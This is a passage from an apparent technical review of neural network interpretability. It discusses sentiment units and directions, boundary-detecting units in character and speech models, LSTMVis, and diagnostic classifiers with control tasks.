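The results were weaker on texts unlike the training data. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, the accuracy of a classifier on all the units levelled off after about ten labelled examples. With the full set of nearly 600,000 examples it reached 95.22%, while a linear classifier on short word sequences reached 95.64%. Radford and colleagues suggest that a network reading byte by byte concentrates on the last few sentences of a long document.

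### Deleting the unit and appending a word

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the importance of the unit and the suspicion about last sentences. They fitted new classifiers to different sets of units from the final cell state of Radford and colleagues' trained network. Their four datasets were the treebank, two collections of short film and customer reviews, and IMDB. The table shows the percentage of test texts that each classifier got right.

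| Units given to the classifier | Treebank | Short film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the unit lowers accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on the treebank accuracy rises slightly. The IMDB figures differ a little from those of Radford and colleagues, probably because Donnelly and Roegiest split the data into training and test sets differently.

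They then drew 100 units at random, trained a classifier on them, and repeated this 1,000 times on the treebank. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit, and some other single units came close to it.

A hundred random units can together predict sentiment better than the best single unit because weak clues add up quickly. If 100 units each gave the right answer 60% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them would be right about 97% of the time. Real units overlap a great deal, so combining them helps less than this, and the classifier weights them instead of counting votes.

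Donnelly and Roegiest also added the word "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test text. They compared classifiers trained on the final cell state with classifiers trained on the mean of each unit's cell values over the whole text. Because IMDB reviews are about ten times longer than the other texts, they also tested those reviews with ten added words.

| Added to the end | Classifier uses | Treebank, 1 word | IMDB, 1 word | IMDB, 10 words |
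|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | final state | 91.76 | 92.28 | 92.28 |
| Nothing | mean | 88.03 | 92.82 | 92.82 |
| "Wonderful" | final state | 52.17 | 91.16 | 50.30 |
| "Wonderful" | mean | 89.13 | 92.87 | 89.73 |
| "Terrible" | final state | 72.16 | 90.69 | 53.17 |
| "Terrible" | mean | 89.02 | 92.91 | 92.68 |

About half of the treebank's sentences are positive, so a classifier that labeled every sentence positive would also score roughly 52.17%. One word at the end outweighed nearly everything before it. These classifiers used all the units, so the problem isn't confined to the sentiment unit.

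Adding "wonderful" to the end of a text affects the mean less than the final state, partly because the mean also includes the values from the rest of the text. The word and the space before it take up 10 bytes, so after a sentence of 100 bytes they supply 10 of the 110 values in the mean. They have their full effect on the final state because they come last. On short texts with no added word, the mean does 3.7 points worse than the final state. Many of the values it averages come from before the network has reached the word that decides the sentiment.

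This is a slightly unfair test of the final state, because a person might also hesitate over a dull-sounding review that ends in "Wonderful". But few people would let that one word decide their answer for almost every review.

### Why both papers can be right

Radford and colleagues show that a classifier using only this unit labels IMDB reviews almost as well as one using all 4,096 units. Donnelly and Roegiest show that a classifier also does almost as well without the unit. It is therefore sufficient for classifying sentiment but not necessary, because the other units together carry much of the same information.

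Donnelly and Roegiest found that the units other than the sentiment unit contain enough information to classify 91.77% of IMDB reviews correctly. This conflicts with Radford and colleagues' conclusion that the sentiment unit contains almost all the network's information about sentiment. Radford and colleagues drew that conclusion because all the units together beat the sentiment unit by only 0.58 points. The small gap shows that the other units add little to what the sentiment unit provides, but not how much they contain themselves.

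Their deletion also affected only the classifier. The network still processed every review with the unit in place, so other units could have picked up sentiment from it through the hidden state. Radford and colleagues' clamping acted on the network itself and changed the text it generated. The unit could therefore affect the network's own predictions even if a classifier can do without it. Removing the unit while the network processes a review would be a more direct test, and a later section covers such experiments.

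According to both papers, the unit's value depends heavily on recent text. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of the *local* sentiment. An ordinary cell whose forget gate stays at 0.99 would keep 37% of its value after 100 bytes, about one sentence, and 13% after 200. If the sentiment unit behaves similarly, a curve that is red for most of a review and turns green in the last sentence is accurate about that sentence but a poor summary of the review. To judge the whole text from a plot, it is safer to look at the curve's average level as well as its final value.

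### Sentiment in transformers

A transformer computes a vector for each token and revises it layer by layer, using a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. Researchers looking for sentiment in these vectors have mostly looked for a direction rather than a single unit. The activation of a direction $d$ at token $t$ is the weighted sum $d \cdot h_t$, where $h_t$ is the token's vector. This gives one number per token, which can be plotted just like a unit's activation. A single unit is the special case in which all the weights but one are zero.

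Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, found such a direction in several families of transformers, including GPT-2 and Pythia. For one version, they divided the vectors of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into two clusters and took the line between the cluster centres. Colouring ordinary text by its activation along this direction gives plots much like those of the sentiment unit, with blue for positive words and red for negative ones. In the later layers, the colour of a word such as "fail" flips when a negation comes before it.

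"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" tested a sentiment direction in Pythia, a transformer, on treebank sentences that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing the direction at every token and layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered the sentiment of the preceding words there. The sentiment unit's jumps at the ends of sentences look similar, though an LSTM has to produce them with gates instead of attention.

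Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, extended this approach to 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their emotion directions differ mainly along an axis from negative to positive emotions, which correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. One experiment, close in design to Li and colleagues' difference row, compared two versions of a message about a marriage in which things had been "really hard" or "really good", followed by identical words about an anniversary party. In the early layers, the activations differed mainly at the changed word, but in the late layers a difference persisted through the shared text. However, the directions mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the next one, and the researchers found no lasting record of how a speaker felt. Such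 a record is less necessary in a transformer, because attention can retrieve the earlier words when they become relevant.

It is less clear how much of the classification depends on such directions. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, built a positive–negative direction from short texts about eight emotions and a neutral category. Removing it at every layer cut accuracy on film-review sentences by 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 points in three models, while removing random directions cut it by less than 1 point. However, a model's state usually has only a small component along a random direction, so removing one may change the state much less than removing the positive–negative direction. The larger drops in accuracy could therefore come partly from a larger change to the state.

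In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They found directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen models, and a classifier that used only a text's activations along these directions labelled 88.66% and 90.70% of tweets correctly. They then compared removing all eight directions with random removals that changed the activations by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered scores by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than the random removals did. On film-review sentences, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, which were not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Khan and colleagues intervened at one layer and Radwan at every layer, so later layers in Khan and colleagues' models may have recovered some of the information. The two studies also used different models, but the results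 fit Antverg and Belinkov's warning about judging units by how well a classifier does with them.

A single direction also describes sentiment incompletely. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, wrote positive and negative versions of the same events in four tones, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as specialists and children. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between positive and negative versions pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience. But for an individual pair of texts, that shared direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared difference between their vectors. Part of the rest varied systematically with tone and audience, and some of it probably reflects the different wording of the two texts. Single units also remain relevant. In a multilingual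 transformer fine-tuned to recognise emotions, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026), in *Lost in Activations*, found that many units varied moderately for joy, while a few varied sharply for sadness. They didn't remove any units, so their study doesn't show whether the model depends on those few.

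## Reading phrase, word and sound boundaries

The sentiment unit sometimes jumped at the end of a phrase, on words with no sentiment of their own. Other units seem to respond to boundaries whatever the text is about. Tracking word boundaries should help a network predict the next character, because the characters that can follow a complete word differ from those that can follow part of one. *Are word boundaries useful for unsupervised language learning?* (2022) found that LSTM language models trained with correct word boundaries did better than those trained without boundaries.

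The easiest boundary to spot on a plot is the end of a plateau. A unit's activation rises at the start of a phrase, stays high and drops when the phrase ends, as the quotation cell's does in the *War and Peace* network. Other units spike for a single token at each boundary and stay low elsewhere.

Sometimes many gates in a layer move slightly at the same moment, but no single curve shows much. If 32 gates each fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, their mean fluctuates by only $0.1/\sqrt{32} \approx 0.018$. A shared rise of 0.05 would then be hard to see in any one curve but clear in the mean. However, gates that move in opposite directions cancel out in the mean.

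In a network that reads from left to right, a unit that follows phrases should drop one token after the phrase ends. After "the old king", for example, the next word could continue the phrase ("himself") or come after it ("died"). If the unit drops at "king" itself, it may be responding to nouns. Backward units in a bidirectional network can mark the end on the last word.

### Selecting and matching spans in LSTMVis

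Strobelt and colleagues built LSTMVis to find plateaus. The user marks a span of text and sets a threshold, and the tool keeps the units whose activation is at or above the threshold at every token in the span. The user can also require the units to be below the threshold just before the span, just after it, or both. The table below uses their example phrase, "a little prince", with invented activations.

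| Unit | met | a | little | prince | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.3, the tool selects every unit except 5, which dips at "little". Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes unit 2. Requiring units to be off at "met" removes unit 3, which is already on there, and requiring them to be off at the full stop removes unit 4. The remaining units, 1 and 6, are on for exactly this phrase.

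The tool then searches the rest of the data for spans with a similar pattern. For a candidate span from token $a$ to token $b$, it collects the units that are on throughout:

$$S_2 = \{c : h_{t,c} \ge \ell \text{ for all } a \le t \le b\}$$

where $\ell$ is the threshold and $h_{t,c}$ is the activation of unit $c$ at token $t$. If the user has required units to be off at the edges, the same condition applies to the candidates. The tool ranks candidates by how many units they share with the original selection, $S_1$. It breaks ties in favour of the candidate with fewer extra units, and then by length.

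| Candidate | $S_2$ | Units shared with $S_1 = \{1, 6\}$ | Units in either set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the old king | 1, 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| his first flight | 1, 5, 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| walked home | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The conditions at the edges make this a search for boundaries. They rule out "the old", because units 1 and 6 are still on at "king". Without these conditions, both "the old" and "the old king" would match, because a unit that is on throughout a span is also on throughout every part of it.

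LSTMVis displays the 50 best matches, one per row, with a heat map of how many selected units are on at each word. It can also colour the words by annotations that the user supplies, such as parts of speech. The annotations give independent evidence of what the matches have in common, because the search uses only the activations. The rule for selecting units misses those that become strongly negative during a phrase, although they could mark it just as well. Running the search again with the sign of every activation reversed would find them.

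### Nesting, phrases and noise

Strobelt and colleagues first tried the tool on an artificial language whose structure they knew. It consists of parentheses nested up to four deep and digits that give the current depth, as in "(1(22)1)". They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol, and its cell states changed mostly at parentheses. When they selected "(4", the start of the fourth level, the tool picked out several units and found other stretches at that depth, of varying lengths. The selected pattern also covered an empty pair of parentheses, so the units were probably not responding only to the digit 4, which occurs just at that depth.

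For real text, they trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles. They selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", with the units switching off at "improvement". All the matches they show were also noun phrases, but with different first words. When they selected a span that started with "has invited", the matches were the openings of other verb phrases.

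Two selected examples are weak evidence, so they followed up outside the tool. For every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the treebank, they recorded which units were on, then projected these patterns onto two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase fell in largely separate regions. This analysis covers far more phrases than the two examples, but they reported no error rate. The separation also doesn't show that the units track where phrases begin and end. Noun phrases often contain "the" and verb phrases contain verbs, so units that respond to types of word would also separate the two.

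Commas often end phrases, so a unit that tracks commas can look like one that tracks phrases. Strobelt and colleagues found that single units with a clear meaning were rare in text, apart from those for quotes, brackets and commas. Comparing "a long, dull film" with "a long dull film" can help tell the two kinds of unit apart. A phrase unit should stay on through both, while a comma unit will change at the comma in the first. Where a phrase ends without punctuation, only the phrase unit should change. The paper doesn't report either comparison.

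They found some interpretable patterns in the hidden states but also "significant noise". With more than about 500 units, a whole layer becomes hard to read. They tried to remove the noise automatically by pruning units or compressing the data, but this made the results harder to interpret, so the tool leaves the filtering to the user. Plots summarising a whole dataset revealed little. They found cell states easier to work with than hidden states, which makes sense for plateaus, since an output gate can keep a stored value out of the hidden state.

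Music gave cleaner results. In an LSTM trained on about 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units switched on at the start of a standard chord progression and switched off when it resolved, even when its length varied. Strobelt and colleagues suggest that single units are more meaningful in data with regular long-term structure. They present the tool as a way to form hypotheses, which the user must test by other means.

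### Word boundaries in character-level networks

At the scale of words, the usual pattern is a spike in activation. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained a one-layer LSTM with 256 units on the first seven million characters of English Wikipedia. They listed the five contexts that activated each unit most strongly and found recognisable patterns in about 40 units, or 16% of the layer. Karpathy's impression was 5%, but both figures depend on judgement.

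The most interesting hidden unit, called the word unit, often peaks at the last letter of a word in the text "its daily paper) grew accordingly". It also peaks after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly", where a word could have ended but didn't.

The unit could be marking the end of a familiar string or predicting a space. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez give two reasons to prefer the first explanation. A closing bracket is a strong sign that a space is coming, yet the unit doesn't peak there. And across the training text, its activation has a correlation of only 0.08 with the probability the network gives to a space.

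They also tested what the whole network had learned about the parts of words, such as "drink" and "ing". They kept its weights fixed and trained a second LSTM to mark the boundaries between parts from its hidden states. The scores below are F1, which combines precision (the share of marked boundaries that are real) and recall (the share of real boundaries that the model marks).

| Boundary | Example | F1 |
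|---|---|---|
| All boundaries inside words | | 53.3 |
| The text so far could be a whole word | drink+ing | 68.9 |
| The text so far could not be a whole word | dis+like | 27.6 |
| The actual end of a word | | 90.9 |

The network therefore seems to have learned where words can end, and it finds the parts of words largely as a by-product. This matches the plot of the word unit, although the scores come from all 256 units together.

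The text still contained spaces, so the unit may have developed to help predict them. Hahn and Baroni (2019), in *Tabula nearly rasa*, ruled this out by training LSTMs on English, German and Italian Wikipedia text with the spaces removed but the punctuation kept. They then chose 10,000 positions, half of them at the end of a word, and correlated each unit's activation with a label of 1 for word-final letters and 0 for the rest.

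The best unit had a correlation of 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. In recurrent networks without gates, the highest correlations were 0.40 to 0.46. Hahn and Baroni at first ignored correlations below 0.70 and missed these units until a reviewer encouraged them to look again.

They tested the units on text they hadn't used to choose them, with a classifier that only sets a threshold on one unit's activation. They ran it on running text and on a balanced set in which the test words didn't appear in the classifier's training data. Chance accuracy on the balanced set is 50%.

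| | Running text, F1: best unit | Running text, F1: all units | New words, accuracy: best unit | New words, accuracy: all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.7 | 93.0 | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| German | 86.6 | 91.9 | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| Italian | 85.6 | 92.2 | 75.5% | 82.9% |

This is good evidence that an LSTM trained on text without spaces can develop a boundary unit. But the unit makes many mistakes on new words, and in English the whole layer does much better. A plot of the best unit alone would therefore understate what the network has learned about boundaries.

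The units tend to make mistakes where part of a word looks like a word itself, or where several words form a fixed expression. The German unit splits *Hauptaufgabe* ("main task") into *haupt*, *auf* and *gabe*, and the English one peaks after "but" in the surname "Buttrich". The Italian unit doesn't peak inside *in seguito a* ("following"), which Italian speakers use as a fixed expression. Hahn and Baroni conclude that the units track linguistic boundaries at several levels, from parts of words to multiword phrases, and that these often coincide with word boundaries.

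### Gates at the boundaries between speech sounds

Speech has no spaces, and its sounds run together. Speech networks, such as those of Tang and colleagues, usually process a recording in frames, so a plot has one value per frame. Researchers look for the boundaries between phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, such as the three in "cat".

Wu and King (2016), in *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, averaged all 256 forget gates of an LSTM that generates speech. The average peaked close to the phoneme boundaries. But the network's input already included the identity of each phoneme and the position of each frame within it, so the gates could have copied the boundaries from the input. Wu and King call the result unsurprising for this reason.

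Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed that problem. They trained LSTM and GRU networks to reproduce their own input, a sequence of 39 acoustic measurements per frame, with no labels. The recordings came from TIMIT, a collection of spoken English sentences with marked phoneme boundaries, which the researchers used only for scoring. Their method has three steps:

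1. Average one kind of gate over all 32 units at each frame, giving $\bar{g}_t$.
2. Compute the change from each frame to the next, $\Delta\bar{g}_t = \bar{g}_{t+1} - \bar{g}_t$.
3. Mark a boundary wherever this change is larger than at both neighbouring frames and above a threshold.

If the average gate values are 0.40, 0.41, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.54, the changes between them are 0.01, −0.01, 0.12 and 0.02. With a threshold of 0.05, the method marks one boundary, where the average rises by 0.12. A marked boundary counts as correct if it lies within 20 milliseconds of a real one.

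Scoring is tricky because a method can find almost every boundary by marking far too many. When Wang, Chung and Lee marked one every 40 milliseconds, recall was 99.99% and precision 55.13%, which gives a respectable F1 of 71.07. They therefore used the R-value, which penalises excess boundaries:

$$\text{R-value} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{(1-R)^2 + O^2} + \frac{|R - 1 - O|}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad O = \frac{R}{P} - 1$$

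where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, both as fractions. A perfect result scores 1, or 100 on the scale that the papers use. Marking a boundary every 40 milliseconds makes $O$ about 0.81, and the score falls to about 30.5. Michel, Räsänen and colleagues (2016), in *Blind phoneme segmentation with temporal prediction errors*, print the formula with a plus sign before the 1, but their own scores follow the version above.

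| Source of the boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.54 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.15 |
| GRU reset gate | 78.94 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.75 |
| LSTM output gate | 61.97 |
| Clustering of similar frames | 81.61 |
| Errors of a two-layer network that predicts the next frame | 76.02 |
| One boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |

Only some gates mark phoneme boundaries. The update gate did best, while the LSTM's output gate did no better than evenly spaced boundaries. The clustering method, which uses no recurrent network, came within a point of the update gate, and the gap was still only 0.8 points with added noise (81.22 against 80.41). The gates may be responding to changes in the sound, which clustering also picks up. A useful control would be a vowel that changes as the speaker says it, like the one in "my", because a gate that tracks phonemes should stay steady through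 it, while one that tracks sound should move.

In both speech studies, the LSTM's forget gates rise near a boundary. A high forget gate keeps the old value, so these plots do not show the network clearing its memory there. It is harder to tell whether the GRU keeps or overwrites its state at a boundary. Wang, Chung and Lee print the equation in which a high update gate overwrites the old state, yet they describe the GRU's gate curves as similar to the forget gate's and roughly the reverse of the input gate's. That pattern would be expected if a high update gate kept the old state, so their software may not match their equation.

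Yi, Li and Sun (2016), in *Generating Chinese Classical Poems with RNN Encoder-Decoder*, plotted changes in the average gate values of a GRU network that processes poems character by character. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, but changes in the reset and update gates roughly follow the word boundaries in their example. They plot only one pair of lines and give no score for how well the two match. Lines of this poetry have five or seven characters, and most words have one or two, so a gate that only tracked the position in the line might produce a similar curve.

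More recent work on speech, such as *A Simple HMM with Self-Supervised Representations for Phone Segmentation* (2024), takes its features from larger pretrained networks such as HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. That paper uses a strict scoring procedure and notes that recent methods commonly use a lenient one. Michel and colleagues' best method had an R-value of 76.4 when each marked boundary could count for only one real boundary, and 80.1 when it could count for two. The scores in the table can therefore be compared with one another but not with scores from other papers.

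### Telling a boundary from uncertainty

Even with the spaces deleted, a unit that spikes at the end of words may be responding to uncertainty, because the next letter is usually easy to guess in the middle of a word and hard to guess at the end. The idea that prediction is harder at word boundaries goes back to Elman, who in 1990 trained a simple recurrent network to predict the next phoneme. According to *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery*, he suggested that the network's largest errors were likely to fall on the first phoneme of a word. Michel and colleagues applied the same idea to sound, marking phoneme boundaries at peaks in a network's prediction error.

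The entropy of the network's prediction measures its uncertainty after token $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{k} P(x_{t+1} = k) \log_2 P(x_{t+1} = k)$$

If 16 letters are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 4 bits. If one letter has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A next-token model already computes these probabilities, so plotting the entropy below a unit's activation takes almost no extra work.

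The most informative places are those where word boundaries and uncertainty about the next letter do not coincide. For example, a network that has just processed "los" in a suitable context can probably guess the next letter of "Los Angeles", even though it follows a word boundary. A boundary unit should spike there, but an uncertainty unit should not. Of the 30 boundaries that Hahn and Baroni's German unit missed most often, three were inside city names like this one, and 24 were inside very common sequences such as *bis heute* ("to date"). They attribute these errors to the unit treating a familiar expression as one item. But familiar expressions are also predictable, so an uncertainty unit could make the same errors. Comparing word boundaries with equal entropy, half of them inside fixed expressions, could separate the two explanations.

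| What the unit may respond to | Control | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces in the text | Train without spaces | Hahn and Baroni |
| A high chance of a space next | Correlate the unit with that probability | Kementchedjhieva and Lopez |
| Particular words | Test on words the classifier hasn't met | Hahn and Baroni |
| Boundary labels in the input | Use only sound as input | Wang, Chung and Lee |
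| Commas | Compare phrases with and without an internal comma | None of these studies |
| Uncertainty about the next token | Compare boundaries with equal entropy | None of these studies |

Wang, Chung and Lee came closest to running the last control by comparing their gates with another network's prediction errors. The gates were better for detecting boundaries, so they can't be an exact copy of those errors, but the comparison doesn't show how far the two signals overlap. Michel and colleagues add that their sound-based network's errors partly measure how much the sound changes. At a phoneme boundary, the label, the sound and the predictability all tend to change within a few frames.

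Boundary plots may also differ between trained networks. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez call themselves "lucky" to have found such a clear word unit and warn that other networks may not have one. The LSTM in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chung, Ahn and Bengio, 2016) has built-in boundary detectors. Each lower layer computes a 0 or a 1 at every character, and a 1 makes the layer pass its contents upwards and erase its cell state before the next character. In their plots, the first layer's detector tends to output a 1 at a space or just after it. It also splits "telephone" after "tele", where many continuations are possible, and they suggest that the network partly relies on surprise.

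Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM*, retrained the network using code from its designers and couldn't reproduce those boundary plots. They then changed only the slope of the function that produces the 0s and 1s. The network predicted text equally well, at 1.27 bits per character, but the ratio of first-layer to second-layer boundaries fell from 4.67 to 1.48. Their best version, at 1.25 bits, marked a boundary at 64% of all characters, far more often than words end. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a network's internal boundaries match those of the language, even when the network is designed to mark boundaries.

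## Testing whether a unit does what its plot suggests

A unit that follows word boundaries closely may still have no effect on the network's predictions, because it could produce the same curve if nothing else in the network responded to it. The table lists four tests that go further than the plot, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Method | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
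| New minimal pairs | Predict the curve for sentences not used to find the unit | The pattern is general | Whether anything depends on the unit |
| Diagnostic classifier | Train a simple model to predict the property from the hidden state | The state contains the information | Whether the network uses it |
| Ablation | Remove the unit and count the errors | The network relies on the unit | What the unit contributes |
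| Clamping | Hold the unit at a chosen value | The value changes the output as expected | Whether the unit has this effect at its ordinary values |

Unlike minimal pairs and classifiers, ablation and clamping change the network while it runs, so only they can show that a unit affects the output.

### New minimal pairs

Researchers have to make the prediction before they make the plot, and it has to be specific enough that the plot could contradict it. An example is "The unit rises by at least 0.5 at 'not', stays up at the next word and doesn't move at 'very'." "The unit responds to negation" is too vague, because almost any movement near "not" would seem to confirm it.

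Lakretz and colleagues used a good design for this in their study of how an LSTM tracks singular and plural. Their sentences have two nouns before the verb, and they varied the number of each noun separately:

- the boy near the car greets the guy
- the boy near the cars greets the guy
- the boys near the car greet the guy
- the boys near the cars greet the guy

If a unit tracks the number of the subject, its curves for "boy" and "boys" should separate and stay apart until the verb. If it tracks the latest noun, the curves should regroup by "car" and "cars" when that noun appears. Sentences in which both nouns have the same number can't distinguish between these explanations. Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each of the four combinations of singular and plural nouns from fixed lists of words, so a chance match is very unlikely to hold across all of them. But a unit could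 pass this test on every sentence without affecting the choice of verb.

### Diagnostic classifiers on an arithmetic network

Hupkes and colleagues turned to classifiers because they couldn't tell from plots what their 15-unit GRU was doing. The network read arithmetic expressions token by token and had to give the answer at the end. They trained 20 copies, each on 15,000 expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers, and analysed the best network.

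The heat map contained other candidates besides units 1 and 12, which changed with the operation. Unit 10 might have been tracking the scope of a minus sign, and the last unit responded to "minus" but also seemed to have other functions. Hupkes and colleagues write that it is hard to tell from the plot whether the network really computes the operation. Knowing that it does would still not explain how it reaches the answer, because there are at least two ways to solve such expressions from left to right.

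In the recursive strategy, the network solves each bracket separately. When a bracket opens, it sets aside the result so far and starts again from zero, and when the bracket closes, it combines the two results. In the cumulative strategy, the network keeps a running total and adds or subtracts each number as it arrives. It doesn't need to store earlier results, but it needs to remember which operation applies after a bracket closes. The table shows how both strategies process "( 5 − ( ( 2 − 3 ) + 7 ) )", which equals −1.

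| Token | ( | 5 | − | ( | ( | 2 | − | 3 | ) | + | 7 | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive result | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Running total | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Operation for the running total | + | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | − | − | − | − | + |

After the 3, the recursive result is −1, the value of the innermost bracket. The running total is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6, because the minus sign outside the bracket turns the one inside into a plus.

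Each row of the table is a hypothesis about what the hidden state contains, and Hupkes and colleagues tested the hypotheses as follows:

1. Run the trained GRU over many expressions and save the hidden state $h_t$ at every token.
2. Write down the value that the strategy requires at each token.
3. Train a linear model, $\hat{y}_t = v \cdot h_t + a$, to predict these values, with the same weights $v$ and constant $a$ at every token.
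4. Compare its predictions with the required values.

The GRU's weights stay fixed throughout. Hupkes and colleagues chose a linear classifier so that it would pick up what is already in the state and do as little computing of its own as possible.

The classifier's predictions correlated much more strongly with the running total (0.95) than with the recursive result (0.52) on 5,000 expressions of nine numbers, which were longer than any in the network's training data. Another classifier predicted the current operation with an accuracy of 0.98 to 1.0 on expressions of up to five numbers, and 0.93 on those with nine.

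The two strategies often require the same value, as they do at five of the 13 tokens in the example, so the recursive classifier would have some success even on a network that only kept a running total. The 0.52 therefore doesn't show that the network is half recursive.

The running-total strategy doesn't fit perfectly either. The classifiers did very well on left-branching expressions, such as "( ( ( 9 − 4 ) + 2 ) − 1 )", and poorly on right-branching ones, such as "( 9 − ( 4 + ( 2 − 1 ) ) )". The GRU itself also made much larger errors on right-branching expressions. The strategy predicts the opposite, because the brackets in a right-branching expression all close at the end, so the network never has to recall an earlier operation.

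Hupkes and colleagues leave this question open. The GRU may rely partly on the most recent operator. In a left-branching expression, that operator always gives the right sign. In the right-branching example, following it would give 9 − 4 + 2 − 1 = 6, although the answer is 4. The operation classifier's accuracy shows that the GRU does more than this, but even some reliance on the most recent operator would make right-branching expressions harder.

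The classifier's predictions also changed a little at every token, but the running total stays constant for several tokens and then jumps. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the GRU approximates the strategy but takes in each number more gradually.

These results don't show what units 1 and 12 do, because the classifiers used all 15 units. The layer encodes the current operation, but that information could be in those two units, in others or in both. Training the classifier on units 1 and 12 alone would show whether they are enough to identify the operation, and removing them from the network would show whether the network needs them.

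Gates are harder to test with a classifier than hidden states are. The output layer takes in the hidden state directly, so a linear classifier resembles what the network does with it. A gate affects the output only after a multiplication and a squashing function, which suggests using a more complex classifier, but Hupkes and colleagues warn that such a classifier may compute properties the network never uses.

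### When the classifier does the work

A classifier can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this matters for ELMo, a language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers. They trained classifiers to predict each word's part of speech from the first layer. As a control, they also trained classifiers to predict a random label assigned to each word, which a classifier can only memorise.

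| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three classifiers do equally well on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% score is weak evidence about ELMo. The linear classifier gives better evidence, though it still memorises a lot.

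Comparing a classifier's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random labels can also change which layer looks better. A linear classifier scored 97.2% on the first layer and 96.6% on the second, but the difference from the random labels was larger on the second (31.4 percentage points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, which helps a classifier that memorises words. Similarly, a classifier that finds negated words may only be recognising "not" and "never", so the test should also require it to label the words that follow them.

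*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels are too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the random task gives it the same label every time, so the best model for that task memorises words. The difference is therefore a useful warning but not an exact measure of how much grammar the network represents. The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how AI systems work internally, presents it as a check on high classifier accuracy.

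The random labels should follow the shortcut the classifier is most likely to use. In recurrent networks, position is an obvious candidate because some units count tokens. If negated clauses tend to come late in the test sentences, a classifier could find them by position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of transformers, controls for position by giving all states at the same position one random label. It also shuffles the real labels among states at the same position to test whether the classifier can tell those states apart.

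### Information that the network doesn't use

A classifier can pass all these controls and still find information that the network does not use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks tell the answers apart.

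They then trained a classifier to predict the tense of new sentences from the last hidden state of a bidirectional LSTM. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for an LSTM trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Chance is 50%. No verb in the classifier's test set appeared in its training set, so memorising words can't explain the result.

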